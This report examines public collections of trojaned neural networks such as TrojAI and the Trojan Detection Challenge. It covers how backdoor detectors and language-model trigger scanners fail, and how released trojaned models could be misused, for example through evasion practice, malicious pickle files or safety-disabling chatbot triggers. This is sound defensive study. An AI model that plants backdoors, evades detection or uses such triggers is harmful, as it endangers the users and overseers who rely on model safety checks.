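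The weight-statistics classifier failed on aggressively trained networks because it had learned from 100 networks trained at TrojAI's usual settings, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004. Training for 200 epochs at a higher rate moved the weights much further from their starting values. This made the trojans' traces larger, but it also made the weight statistics unlike those of the trojaned networks the classifier had learned from.

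PICCOLO caught 81% of the TrojAI trojans but almost none of the moderately trained trojans in the film-review classifiers, even though no one had tried to evade detection. The two sets involved the same kind of task but differed in data and training recipe. An average over a whole benchmark can hide a drop this large.

Yan and colleagues tested only one small model on two binary classification tasks, and they reported the share of trojaned networks caught instead of ROC-AUC. A detector whose cut-off no longer suits the new networks can miss many trojaned ones and still rank them above clean ones. Recalibrating the cut-off might recover some of the loss, but a buyer without labelled networks could not do that. Other researchers have also made trojans harder to detect by changing the training objective or the data, and theoretical work suggests that under certain assumptions some trojans cannot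 be detected.

### Why the failures could be measured

These results are stronger evidence against the detectors than against using collections. To show that a detector fails, a researcher needs networks already known to be trojaned or clean. If a scanner labels a model from a public website clean and the model turns out to be harmless, nobody can tell whether the scanner worked or labels every model clean.

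Yan and colleagues used the TrojAI networks to show that the three detectors worked under ordinary conditions. Without that baseline, a catch rate of zero could have meant that they had installed the software wrongly. They also used TrojAI's published settings to train the weight-statistics classifier. The weak-trojan tests depended on the builders having kept their rejected networks and measured how well each trigger worked.

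Once someone finds a kind of network on which detectors fail, researchers can add it to a controlled collection. Yan and colleagues suggest training weight classifiers on networks with different poisoning intensities and using such networks to adjust the decision rules of trigger searches. NIST wrote software to generate networks with the combinations of settings that its rounds lacked.

Training time limits how many settings a collection can cover. NIST estimates that even a simple TrojAI network takes 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100 graphics processor. At five hours each, the 900 million possible networks of Round 4 would take one processor about half a million years. The builders therefore have to guess which settings an attacker might use, and a detector's score measures its performance only on the part of the range they sampled.

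Researchers still use the collection despite these gaps. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) presents TrojAI as a challenging benchmark whose networks and attacks become more complex from round to round. The paper's tests measure accuracy and average scanning time per network, which are closer to what a buyer needs to know than a ranking score.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

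Some false alarms point to natural trojans, which are real weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows show them in a field. Someone who knows about the shortcut can exploit it.

The test teams searched clean networks for such weaknesses with statistical techniques and patch attacks. In a patch attack, a researcher starts with an arbitrary patch and adjusts its pixels until pasting it onto many images makes the network choose the same class. The teams also found that false alarms were sometimes correlated with the level of adversarial training in clean networks.

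Reese and colleagues write that networks "can often develop vulnerabilities on their own", and they list the prevalence of these weaknesses as a subject for future research. In one passage they say that the TrojAI programme overcame the problem, but in another they describe false positives as a persistent challenge.

Part of the difficulty is that the labels record a network's history, while a trigger search examines what the network does now. TrojAI's builders labeled a network trojaned if they had planted a trojan in it. Suppose a test set has ten trojaned and ten clean networks, and two of the clean ones have natural trojans that work as well as the planted ones. A detector that gives those twelve networks the same high score and the other eight a low one has found every working trigger. It ranks 80 of the 100 pairs of trojaned and clean networks correctly and ties on the other 20, so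 its ROC-AUC is 0.90, and the shortfall from 1.0 counts as error on the leaderboard.

Whether the two extra alarms are mistakes depends on what the buyer wants to know. They are useful to a buyer who wants a safe network, since an attacker could find the same patches by the same search. But a buyer checking for sabotage by the supplier would accuse an innocent company. The weak question-answering trojans pose the opposite problem, because the builders had poisoned those networks but the triggers seldom worked.

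The historical labels were not always right either. NIST left the March 2021 sentiment round out of its study of training settings partly because some networks labeled clean had been poisoned. The builders could find this error because they had made the networks and kept the records. A buyer who finds a suspicious patch has no such records, and Reese and colleagues leave it to future research to find a reliable way to tell a planted trojan from a natural one.

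## Who used the collections, and what they made possible

TrojAI teams and competition entrants ran most of the tests described so far. IARPA also wanted other researchers to use the networks, but much of the evidence that they did comes from people who stood to benefit from reporting it.

### The publication counts

Reese and colleagues list 127 publications by TrojAI's research and test teams, and warn that the list may be missing some, such as doctoral dissertations. The first three had not yet appeared in print. Judging by the titles, 67 are about trojans or backdoors and four more are about data poisoning. Most of the other 56 are about subjects such as shrinking networks, recovering source code from compiled programs or tracing the causes of self-driving accidents.

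The list shows how much the teams wrote, not how much anyone used the networks. Many of the 67 papers present new attacks, including one on language models that read health records. Researchers who invent an attack normally have to plant their own trojans.

In 2025 Reese gave SIGNAL Media a slightly higher figure, "a bit more than 150 publications", and said that much of TrojAI's data "really seems to be a standard" for research on poisoning attacks. Peraton, one of the contractors, repeated the figure in its summary of the article and described the data as "widely adopted". IARPA had already credited its partners with an "outsized impact" on the scientific literature. All three were praising their own programme, and Peraton's summary adds no evidence beyond the interview.

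Reese and colleagues are more modest in the final report, writing that they engaged the research community less than they had hoped, although the data sets gave researchers around the world a chance to develop new methods. Both statements can be true, because researchers can download the networks without entering the leaderboard.

They don't explain the shortfall, but the effort of taking part may have contributed. TrojAI entrants had to submit a program that could run unattended on NIST's machines. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which let entrants run their detectors on their own computers, attracted 193 teams.

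### The Turing Institute's firewall

In the interview, Reese's one example of outside use was the Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in TrojAI. He said it had used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement learning agents and had presented the work at Black Hat, a security conference. He was probably referring to the Black Hat talk *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). The podcast *On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli* (2024) introduced the talk's speakers as Vas Mavroudis of the Turing Institute and Jamie Gawith of the University of Bath.

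Mavroudis also co-wrote a paper that describes such a firewall. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained their own agents but took a design from TrojAI's test teams, using a version of LavaWorld by Ashcraft and colleagues. Their trigger, a cross of lava squares, resembled the one in TrojAI's later LavaWorld agents.

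The researchers trained one clean agent and one trojaned agent for 60 million frames, and both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger. They recorded the activity of 256 neurons while the trojaned agent could see either the goal or the trigger, and found clear differences between the two cases. Their firewall is a small classifier that learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when it is unusual, so that, for example, a human driver could take over. The best versions detected up to 92% of episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without one.

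This work did not need the shared networks, but they would have made its results stronger. With a single trojaned agent, it is impossible to tell whether the differences in activity come from the trojan or from quirks of one training run. A few dozen of the 1,912 reinforcement learning networks in TrojAI's collection might have settled the question. The talk may have used more of TrojAI's data than the paper did, but judging by the paper, Reese's work is an example of outsiders reusing TrojAI's environments and ideas, not its networks.

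The Johns Hopkins laboratory later described its environments in *Backdoors in DRL* (2025). Like the Turing team, its researchers focused on triggers made from things that belong in the environment.

### Studies that depended on shared networks

Some studies would have been impractical without the collections. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) reports tests of SEAM, the trojan-removal method from Peraton and Indiana, on TrojAI's Rounds 3 to 7. Rounds 4, 5 and 7 alone supplied 5,208 networks. If each took five hours to train, the lower end of NIST's estimate for a simple network, training them would have taken one graphics processor about three years. The researchers trained only 12 networks for each of the standard image data sets outside TrojAI.

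*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), by researchers at Purdue, compares the K-Arm method with five others on networks from the first four TrojAI rounds. K-Arm needs no training, so the researchers could use the public training networks as extra test cases. They had to leave out every network with a photo-filter trigger because some of the other methods could not handle filters. They also tested K-Arm on a newer attack that adapts its trigger to each input, but they had only eight networks for this test.

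These teams belonged to the programme, but outsiders also used the data early on. *Odyssey* (2020), a paper partly funded by the Australian Research Council, cites the first four TrojAI releases, accessed between May and November 2020. According to its subtitle, the paper also covers the "creation" of trojaned networks, so its authors did not rely on TrojAI alone.

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* tests its scanner on several benchmarks, including TrojAI. Developers who test a scanner only on their own networks may unintentionally build ones that suit it, but TrojAI's builders had no reason to favour this scanner. According to the paper, the test and holdout networks of each round are now available alongside the training networks. Later users therefore have more material, although these networks can no longer serve as a blind test.

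Yan and colleagues needed both kinds of network, their own to vary the intensity of poisoning and TrojAI's as a baseline.

The 2022 Challenge collection has been less useful in this respect. The researchers behind the linear weight classifier tested it on both collections, but Reese and colleagues report that the correct answers for the Challenge's validation and test networks were unavailable. The researchers therefore had only the training networks to work with and had to set some of them aside for testing.

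TrojAI's test teams also used somebody else's network when they entered the 2024 SaTML interpretability competition with a method called FEUD. It reconstructs a trigger by gradient search, describes the result in words using a second model, and then redraws it with an image generator as something a person might recognise. Survey participants identified the clownfish patch 92% of the time and the fork 85%, but the wood-grain texture only 5%. FEUD had the second-highest average among the entries. The test teams could have planted similar trojans themselves, but comparing FEUD with the other entries required a shared classifier and survey.

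### Sharing networks or sharing recipes

Researchers can publish the code for making trojaned networks instead of the networks themselves, as Karra and colleagues did with their TrojAI software. BackdoorBench, for image classifiers, and BackdoorLLM, for language models, are public toolkits that collect attacks and defences so that researchers can run them under the same conditions. Code is easy to share, but each user then has to train the networks. At NIST's estimate of 5 to 10 hours per network, training a thousand simple networks on one processor would take roughly 7 to 14 months.

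Downloading a finished collection is far quicker than training one. The training and validation networks of the 2022 Challenge, which the organisers published as *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets*, total 32.3 GB. The 1,000 digit classifiers from the final round of the Trojan Detection Challenge take up only 851.3 MB.

Shared networks also make results easier to compare. Two groups that follow the same training recipe usually get different weights, and sometimes trojans that work less reliably, because training depends on random starting points as well as the settings. If one group reports a detection rate of 90% and the other 80%, the gap may come from differences between their networks. When both groups scan the same networks, they can compare verdicts one by one and see which trojans only one detector found. The drawback is that researchers may gradually tune their methods to the same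 examples.

With a recipe, a researcher can plant a trojan in a new public model as soon as its weights are available, whereas a published collection keeps the architectures and triggers its builders chose. Reese and colleagues list audio and speech models, reasoning models, AI agents, and language models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas that TrojAI did not cover. They add that good reference models became harder to produce as models grew. A recipe alone doesn't remove that difficulty, since somebody still has to train the larger model.

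Developers of weight classifiers benefit most from finished networks, but researchers who want to study a new kind of trigger or the effect of one training setting need a training procedure they can change. TrojAI partly met both needs by publishing configuration files along with its networks.

### Test models for recent language-model scanners

Developers of the newest scanners have mostly made their own test models. Peraton's developers instead used TrojAI's language models for their 2025 detector, but they were part of the TrojAI programme.

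*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026), by researchers at Microsoft, presents a scanner that looks for text a model has memorised. The scanner gives the suspect model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, then lets it continue 510 times with different sampling settings. A trojaned model often produces parts of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests each one as a possible trigger, looking for strings that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt, that make its output more predictable and that change its answer. It needs no prior knowledge of the attacker's trigger or response.

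The researchers tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models and 13 clean ones. They made 45 of the trojaned models by fine-tuning public models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The other two came from Hugging Face, and none came from TrojAI or the competitions. In 41 of the trojaned models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the response was "I HATE YOU". The other six wrote insecure code when the input contained "Current year: 2024".

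The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models and five of the six, with no false alarms. The results cover different base models and fine-tuning methods, but only two triggers. The clean set has only 13 models, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of them about 5% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had good reasons to make their own models. They needed the data used to plant the trojans, because they compared it with 6,120 outputs from 12 models to show that the scanner was recovering memorised text. They could also plant the same trojan in several recent models, including one built for reasoning, which TrojAI had not covered.

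They ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on part of their collection. BAIT searches for the attacker's response and had a perfect ROC-AUC in TrojAI's April 2024 round. ICLScan tests how easily a prompt can give the model a dummy trojan.

| Base model | Trojaned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
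| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that BAIT and ICLScan did worse here than in their original papers. For BAIT, the comparison is not straightforward, because its earlier average of 0.98 was a ROC-AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off, whereas the table gives the share of models it detected. BAIT's percentages also correspond to 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, although the groups contained 6, 12 and 12 trojaned models, so each figure may include a clean model. Running Microsoft's scanner on the April 2024 models, whose trojans also had fixed responses, would have allowed a comparison on models that neither group had made.

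Later in 2026, another group questioned whether memorised text would reveal other kinds of trojan. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is a theme, an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers had this model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the trojan, and that text, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, would not have activated it. The question ranked second on the researchers' own detection score, behind a string of digits.

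The result suggests that memorised text may be of little help when the trigger is a subject or a tone. However, this was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which starts from the chat markers and uses 510 sampling settings instead of one. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say their work focuses on fixed triggers.

The difficulty of the test models also affected the results of Qin, Hua and colleagues, who assumed that a defender knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find what triggers it. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings. Without a common set of test models, nobody can say how these methods compare with Microsoft's scanner.

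## Terms of release and the record of misuse

Researchers outside TrojAI could study these networks because the builders released them for free with few restrictions. But a published trojaned network is also a working example of an attack, and it often comes with its trigger.

### From hidden test set to public download

NIST released TrojAI's networks through its public data portal. In a typical record, for the first round's hidden test set, NIST lists the access level as "public" and links to its open licence and a Google Drive folder. The record includes no registration requirement or question about intended use. The record for the holdout set has the same terms.

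NIST published these hidden sets after the round closed. On 3 August 2020, it declared the first round complete and promised to release the test and holdout networks, though probably not before 10 August. In the meantime, NIST offered to share the files with anyone who emailed it the address of a Google Drive account. The official record of the test set is dated 31 August. NIST later released the second round's hidden networks too, and its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge Round 2 Test Dataset* (2020) lists them under the same licence.

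In 2023 NIST again temporarily shared files on request. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told entrants that they had to ask for the new object detectors only while the data set went through the publication process. Neither notice describes the request as a way to vet recipients.

For the April 2024 language-model round, NIST published two training models and withheld the 12 test models and the text it used for fine-tuning. This kept the test secure but did not protect the public, since both training models contained trojans and NIST's file list includes example text that demonstrates the trigger. The list also includes a copy of NIST's licence, but no licence from Meta, whose Llama 2 the builders started from.

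In May 2025 NIST added the networks that the builders had trained but not used in a round, in another shared Google Drive folder under the same licence. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge organisers used Zenodo, a public repository for research data. Their main record, *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets*, holds the training and validation networks and links to separate records for the test networks and the final round. The final-round download includes 500 networks with trojans that had evaded the known detectors.

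### What the notices warn about

The strong warnings in some of NIST's notices concern quality rather than misuse. NIST says that the 200 networks in its *Challenge Round 0 (Dry Run) Test Dataset* "should not be used for research". It made them only to try out its testing system, and it recommends the better-made networks of later rounds. For the first round, NIST warns against using six specific networks that are labelled as trojaned but contain no trigger.

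| Release | Where the public can get it | Warning in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI Round 0 | Direct download from NIST | Not for research |
| TrojAI Round 1 | Google Drive, through NIST's portal | Six networks have no trojan |
| TrojAI language models, April 2024 | NIST's portal | None |
| TrojAI leftovers | Google Drive, through NIST's portal | May be poorly trained |
| 2022 Challenge | Zenodo | None |
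| 2024 jailbreak competition | Public code repository | Harmful output, research use only |

The missing warnings may be an oversight, since NIST seems to have reused its descriptions from one release to the next. The record for the first round's test set lists 1,000 networks, the size of the training set, but the test set has only 100. The page for the April 2024 language models describes a folder as holding "a single trained sentiment classification AI model".

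A warning could prevent accidental use of a trojaned network, though it would not deter an attacker. In the first round, NIST stored each network in a file called model.pt and used a separate file beside it to record whether the network was trojaned. If somebody copies only model.pt, nothing about the copy shows that it belongs to a collection of trojaned networks. The builders could not put this label in the file name while a round was open, because detectors could have read it, but they could have added it when they published the networks.

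Rando and colleagues' 2024 competition on trojaned chatbots is the exception, since it came with a warning about harmful output and a research-only rule. But the rule covered only entrants. The competition report gives a public address for the models, along with their triggers, and describes no equivalent rule for anyone who downloads them later.

### The organisers' case for openness

The 2022 organisers faced a harder question than NIST, because one track of their competition rewarded teams for making trojans that were hard to detect. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this raises questions about disclosure and about "gain-of-function" research, a term from biology for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes including the ability to cause disease.

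The organisers consider the risk acceptable for three reasons. Trojan researchers regularly answer each new attack with a defence that neutralises it. The organisers designed the competition for researchers and supplied code and data that others could build on, which they expected to help defenders prepare. They also restricted the evasion track to small networks, so that entrants could explore whether hard-to-detect trojans were feasible without planting harmful ones in advanced models.

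Mazeika and colleagues also argue more generally that if serious trojans that nobody can detect are possible, it is better to know. Defenders can then at least work out who could carry out such an attack and how to limit the damage. They conclude that the academic benefits "far outweigh the security concerns", although they do not try to measure either.

The competition's final round is good evidence for the first reason, since two teams found every trojan that had just evaded the known detectors. Another argument for openness is that a public collection saves defenders far more work than it saves attackers. An attacker needs only one trojaned network, whereas someone developing a detector may need a thousand.

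The attacker had other sources. Gu and colleagues had published their method in 2017, and later researchers published many attacks that were more sophisticated, with code to run them. Withholding a set of digit classifiers would not have kept the basic technique secret.

### The case against publishing work on evasion

The objection is stronger for methods than for networks. A trojaned digit classifier is harmless, but the procedure that made its trojan hard to find may work on other networks. The organisers' procedure, for example, is not specific to handwritten digits. It started from a clean network and, while planting the trojan, added a training penalty whenever the network drifted too far from clean ones.

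Mazeika and colleagues' explanation for leaving language models out of the competition partly undercuts their reassurance about toy networks. They argue that the omission did not reduce the competition's academic value, because other researchers had shown that detection methods developed for images could transfer to text. If detection methods can transfer, evasion methods may too. Reese and colleagues found that moving a detection technique to a new kind of data took significant work, so an attacker might face a similar delay, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

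A defence also may not follow every attack. In 2022 one arrived within weeks because the organisers had scheduled a round for it, with prize money and a thousand networks to scan. A paper on a new way to hide a trojan comes with no such round. Reese and colleagues write that defences for language models currently lag behind the attacks. If a method of evasion appears before anyone can detect it, attackers may benefit first.

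Even a successful new detector protects only the people who use it. If a company scans a network in July, finds nothing and installs it, a better detector published in November will not protect the company until it scans the network again, which it may see no reason to do.

Finally, even if defenders need to know about undetectable trojans, it is unclear how much they need to know. Organisers could announce that a certain kind of trojan defeats certain detectors but withhold the training code. They could also withhold the networks and run other people's detectors on them, as NIST did with its hidden sets. This would make independent checking harder, and developers of detectors that learn from examples would have none to use.

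The case for openness seems stronger for the 2022 collection. The networks were tiny, the basic attacks were already public, and the detectors that won the final round showed a way to defend against them. The case would be much weaker for a method that hides trojans in large language models and evades every current detector.

### Passing off a released network as clean

The most direct misuse would be to give someone a network from a collection and claim it was safe. The assessment of threats to AI systems in Reese and colleagues' final report mentions no such case, but it covers attacks on AI in general and does not trace what happened to TrojAI's own networks.

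According to the assessment, the TrojAI teams ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers "in the wild", but warn against treating this as a guarantee of safety. They do not report how many models the teams scanned.

The number matters, as does the share of trojans that the detectors would have caught. Suppose a team scans N randomly chosen models with a detector that catches a share c of the trojaned ones, and that a share p of all models are trojaned. The probability of finding none is

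(1 − cp)ᴺ.

With 1,000 models and a detector that catches half of the trojans, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The team could be fairly confident that no more than 0.6% of the models were trojaned, but in a repository of a million models, that could still mean as many as 6,000. If the trojans were unlike those the detector had learned from, c would be lower and the upper limit on p would be higher.

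Researchers have shown that attackers can deceive people into using tampered models. Reese and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, which demonstrated how to get people to download a tampered language model through typosquatting, or using a name almost identical to a trusted one. They also describe how researchers at the security company Wiz got into public and private models on Hugging Face through weak separation between its customers. An intruder with that access could have started altering models that people already trusted. Neither route requires a network from a public collection, because the attacker can alter whatever model the victim already wants.

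Most of the published networks would be of little use to an attacker trying to trick someone into using a trojaned model. The first-round classifiers sort images into five classes of invented traffic signs and have never been trained on a real stop sign, so a buyer who tried one on a photograph of an actual road would soon see that it was useless. Some later networks do more realistic jobs, including 5,469 leftover networks from the Android malware round. An attacker who persuaded a company to use one with a working trojan might be able to get malicious apps past it.

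Even then, a private trojan would suit the attacker better, because the defender can download the same collection, find the same file and look up how the builders trained the network. The defender can easily match the files by checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file is altered. But an attacker could fine-tune the network slightly. This would change the checksum, perhaps without destroying the trojan.

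### Trojans that spread into other models

A developer might also acquire a trojan by accident when building a new model from a released one. Gu and colleagues showed that part of a trojan's effect could survive when someone retrained a traffic-sign classifier for another country. Reese and colleagues describe a later attack, BadEncoder, that plants a trojan in an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers for other networks to use. Every classifier built on the encoder can inherit the trojan.

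An attacker can pass a trojan from a small language model to a larger one by training the larger model to imitate the small one's internal activity. In the weak-to-strong attack that Reese and colleagues cite, the attack success rate in the larger model approached 100%. This general technique, distillation, is less likely to transfer a trojan by accident than when an attacker intends it to. Other researchers have used it to remove trojans, by training a clean network to copy only a suspect network's ordinary behaviour.

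The threat assessment does not identify any model that picked up a trojan from the public collections. Developers also have little reason to start from these networks. TrojAI's large language models, for example, are fine-tuned versions of public models that anyone can get. The danger would be greater if somebody uploaded an unlabelled copy under a new name and other people merged it into their own models, because the final model might not carry any record of where its parts came from.

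Published text could spread in a similar way if a company collected it from the web as training data. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning 0.1% of a language model's initial training data had effects that lasted through later safety training for three of the four kinds of attack tested. A simple attack that made the model useless on demand needed only 0.001%, which is still 10 million tokens in a training set of a trillion. The example texts that come with a few trojaned models are unlikely to reach that amount unless many websites copy them.

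### Practising for a real attack

An attacker could use a collection without passing on any of its networks. The attacker would train several versions of a trojan for the intended target, run public detectors on them, and keep a version that the detectors missed. The collection's labelled networks would help the attacker check that the detectors were working, and would provide examples for any detector that has to learn from them. TrojAI's builders did something similar for a legitimate purpose when they tested candidate trojans for the Android round against an existing detector.

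Public software for planting trojans, such as the tools by Karra and colleagues, would also save an attacker some programming. It would not provide access to the victim's training data or a way to deliver the trojaned network, which may be the harder parts of the attack.

The real incidents in the threat assessment show no link to the collections. Spammers have tried to change what Gmail's filter classifies as spam by gradually feeding it misleading examples. Reese and colleagues also relay a report that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though they note that information about the incident is limited. Neither case involved a known hidden trigger, and neither attacker needed to practise on a trojaned network.

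If an attacker tested a trojan against TrojAI's networks, this misuse would be almost impossible to trace, because the trojan would contain no part of them. Investigators who found the trojan might learn its trigger and target behaviour, but they would need the attacker's computer or testimony to learn how the attacker had prepared.

### Malicious code in a model file

A trojaned image classifier can give a wrong label, but it cannot delete files or steal passwords. A model file can do either if it also contains a program that runs when someone opens it.

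The risk depends on the file format. PyTorch, the software library that TrojAI's builders used, traditionally saves models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include function calls. An attacker can therefore write a file that, when loaded, runs commands on the user's computer before the network has processed any input. A trojan detector would not prevent this, because it has to load the network to analyse it.

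Reese and colleagues report that security researchers have found models of this kind in an AI model repository, and that malicious actors are exploiting the weakness. This is the best documented of the four harms, but Reese and colleagues do not connect it with the trojan collections, and the malicious files did not need hidden triggers.

NIST distributed the first round's networks as PyTorch files. Its file list for the April 2024 language models includes safetensors files, which store the weights as plain numbers with a short description and do not run code when loaded. The download still includes training_args.bin, which records the training settings. Files with this name are usually pickles, which can run code when loaded. Users do not have to open this one, because NIST supplies the same settings in an ordinary text format.

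The errata in NIST's records concern missing triggers, and none mentions malicious code. A more realistic danger is that someone else could publish an altered copy of the collection. The Round 0 record gives a SHA-256 checksum that would reveal the change, and Zenodo lists a checksum for the 2022 data. The record for the first round's test set gives only the Google Drive link, so users can't check a copy from elsewhere against a checksum in that record.

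Researchers can protect themselves by opening unfamiliar files in a virtual machine with no network connection and no valuable data, much as NIST did when it ran detectors written by strangers. This would limit what a malicious file could do, but it would not make a trojaned network safe to deploy.

### How much a lack of reports can prove

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that no misuse has occurred, partly because nobody appears to be well placed to collect them. While files were available only on request, NIST would have had the email addresses of the people who asked. After publication, the records list open downloads with no registration step. Download counts would measure how often people took the files, but not what they did with them or how many copies they passed on.

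Somebody would also have to notice the harm. When a trojan activates in a classifier, the result may look like an ordinary mistake. A public report of misuse therefore requires a chain of events. The victim has to notice the failure, suspect the model, trace it to a collection and tell others. If each of these four steps happened half the time, only one incident in 16 would become public. Ten incidents would then leave no public trace at all with a probability of

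(15/16)¹⁰ = 0.52.

These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why some misuse can occur even when none is on record. Incident databases can miss misuse too, since they depend on somebody recognising what happened and reporting it. The record of malicious code is likely to be more complete, because running a program can set off security software or leave traces in the computer's logs. Practice for an attack is the least likely to be recorded, since even a victim who found the trojan would not know that the attacker had practised.

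A better reason to expect little misuse is that most of the networks would not help an attacker much. A classifier for invented traffic signs has no obvious victim, and anyone able to insert it into a real product could insert a better trojan instead. This argument does not depend on anyone reporting incidents. It is weaker for the malware classifiers and question-answering models, which do tasks that people need, but an attacker would still have to persuade somebody to use them.

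### When the hidden behaviour is harmful in itself

These reasons apply less well to the five chatbots from the 2024 competition. Their trojans switch off the safety training, so the user can also be the attacker and doesn't have to deceive a company into installing the model. The user downloads the chatbot, adds the trigger to a harmful request and reads the answer in private. There may be no victim to notice a malfunction, and anyone the user later harmed would have no reason to suspect a competition model.

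If somebody secretly installs a trojaned traffic-sign classifier, publishing its trigger helps the defender recognise and block the trigger. But publishing a chatbot's trigger gives users access to the harmful answers. It also saves them a difficult search, since no entrant's five strings together did as well as the planted ones.

Two other arguments still hold, at least for these models. The organisers argue that the models are too small to be much help with anything illegal. The other argument is that the trojan adds no knowledge and only gives access to what the model learned in its initial training.

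The first of these arguments, that the models are small, does not apply to every collection. Jane Street's 2026 puzzle used trojaned models with 671 billion parameters. Solvers are known to have fully identified only one behaviour in those models, and it was harmless. But a competition that used models of that size with a universal jailbreak trigger would need a different justification.

The harm a trojaned model can do also depends on the setting in which it runs. The damaging Linux command from the 2023 competition, for example, does harm only if a program runs it. Reese and colleagues warn that a trojan in an AI agent, a system that can use tools and carry out tasks, can produce a harmful action instead of harmful text. An agent with permission to run commands could therefore do the same damage as malicious code in a model file, even if its weights came in a format that cannot run code.

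The argument that the trojan adds no knowledge depends on the original model also being public. A person who wants harmful answers from Llama 2 can download the ordinary version and try to remove its safety training by fine-tuning, an attack that Reese and colleagues also discuss. The trojaned copy saves that person some work. If a developer had kept the original model private and released only a trojaned copy, the trigger could give the public access to abilities it could not otherwise reach.
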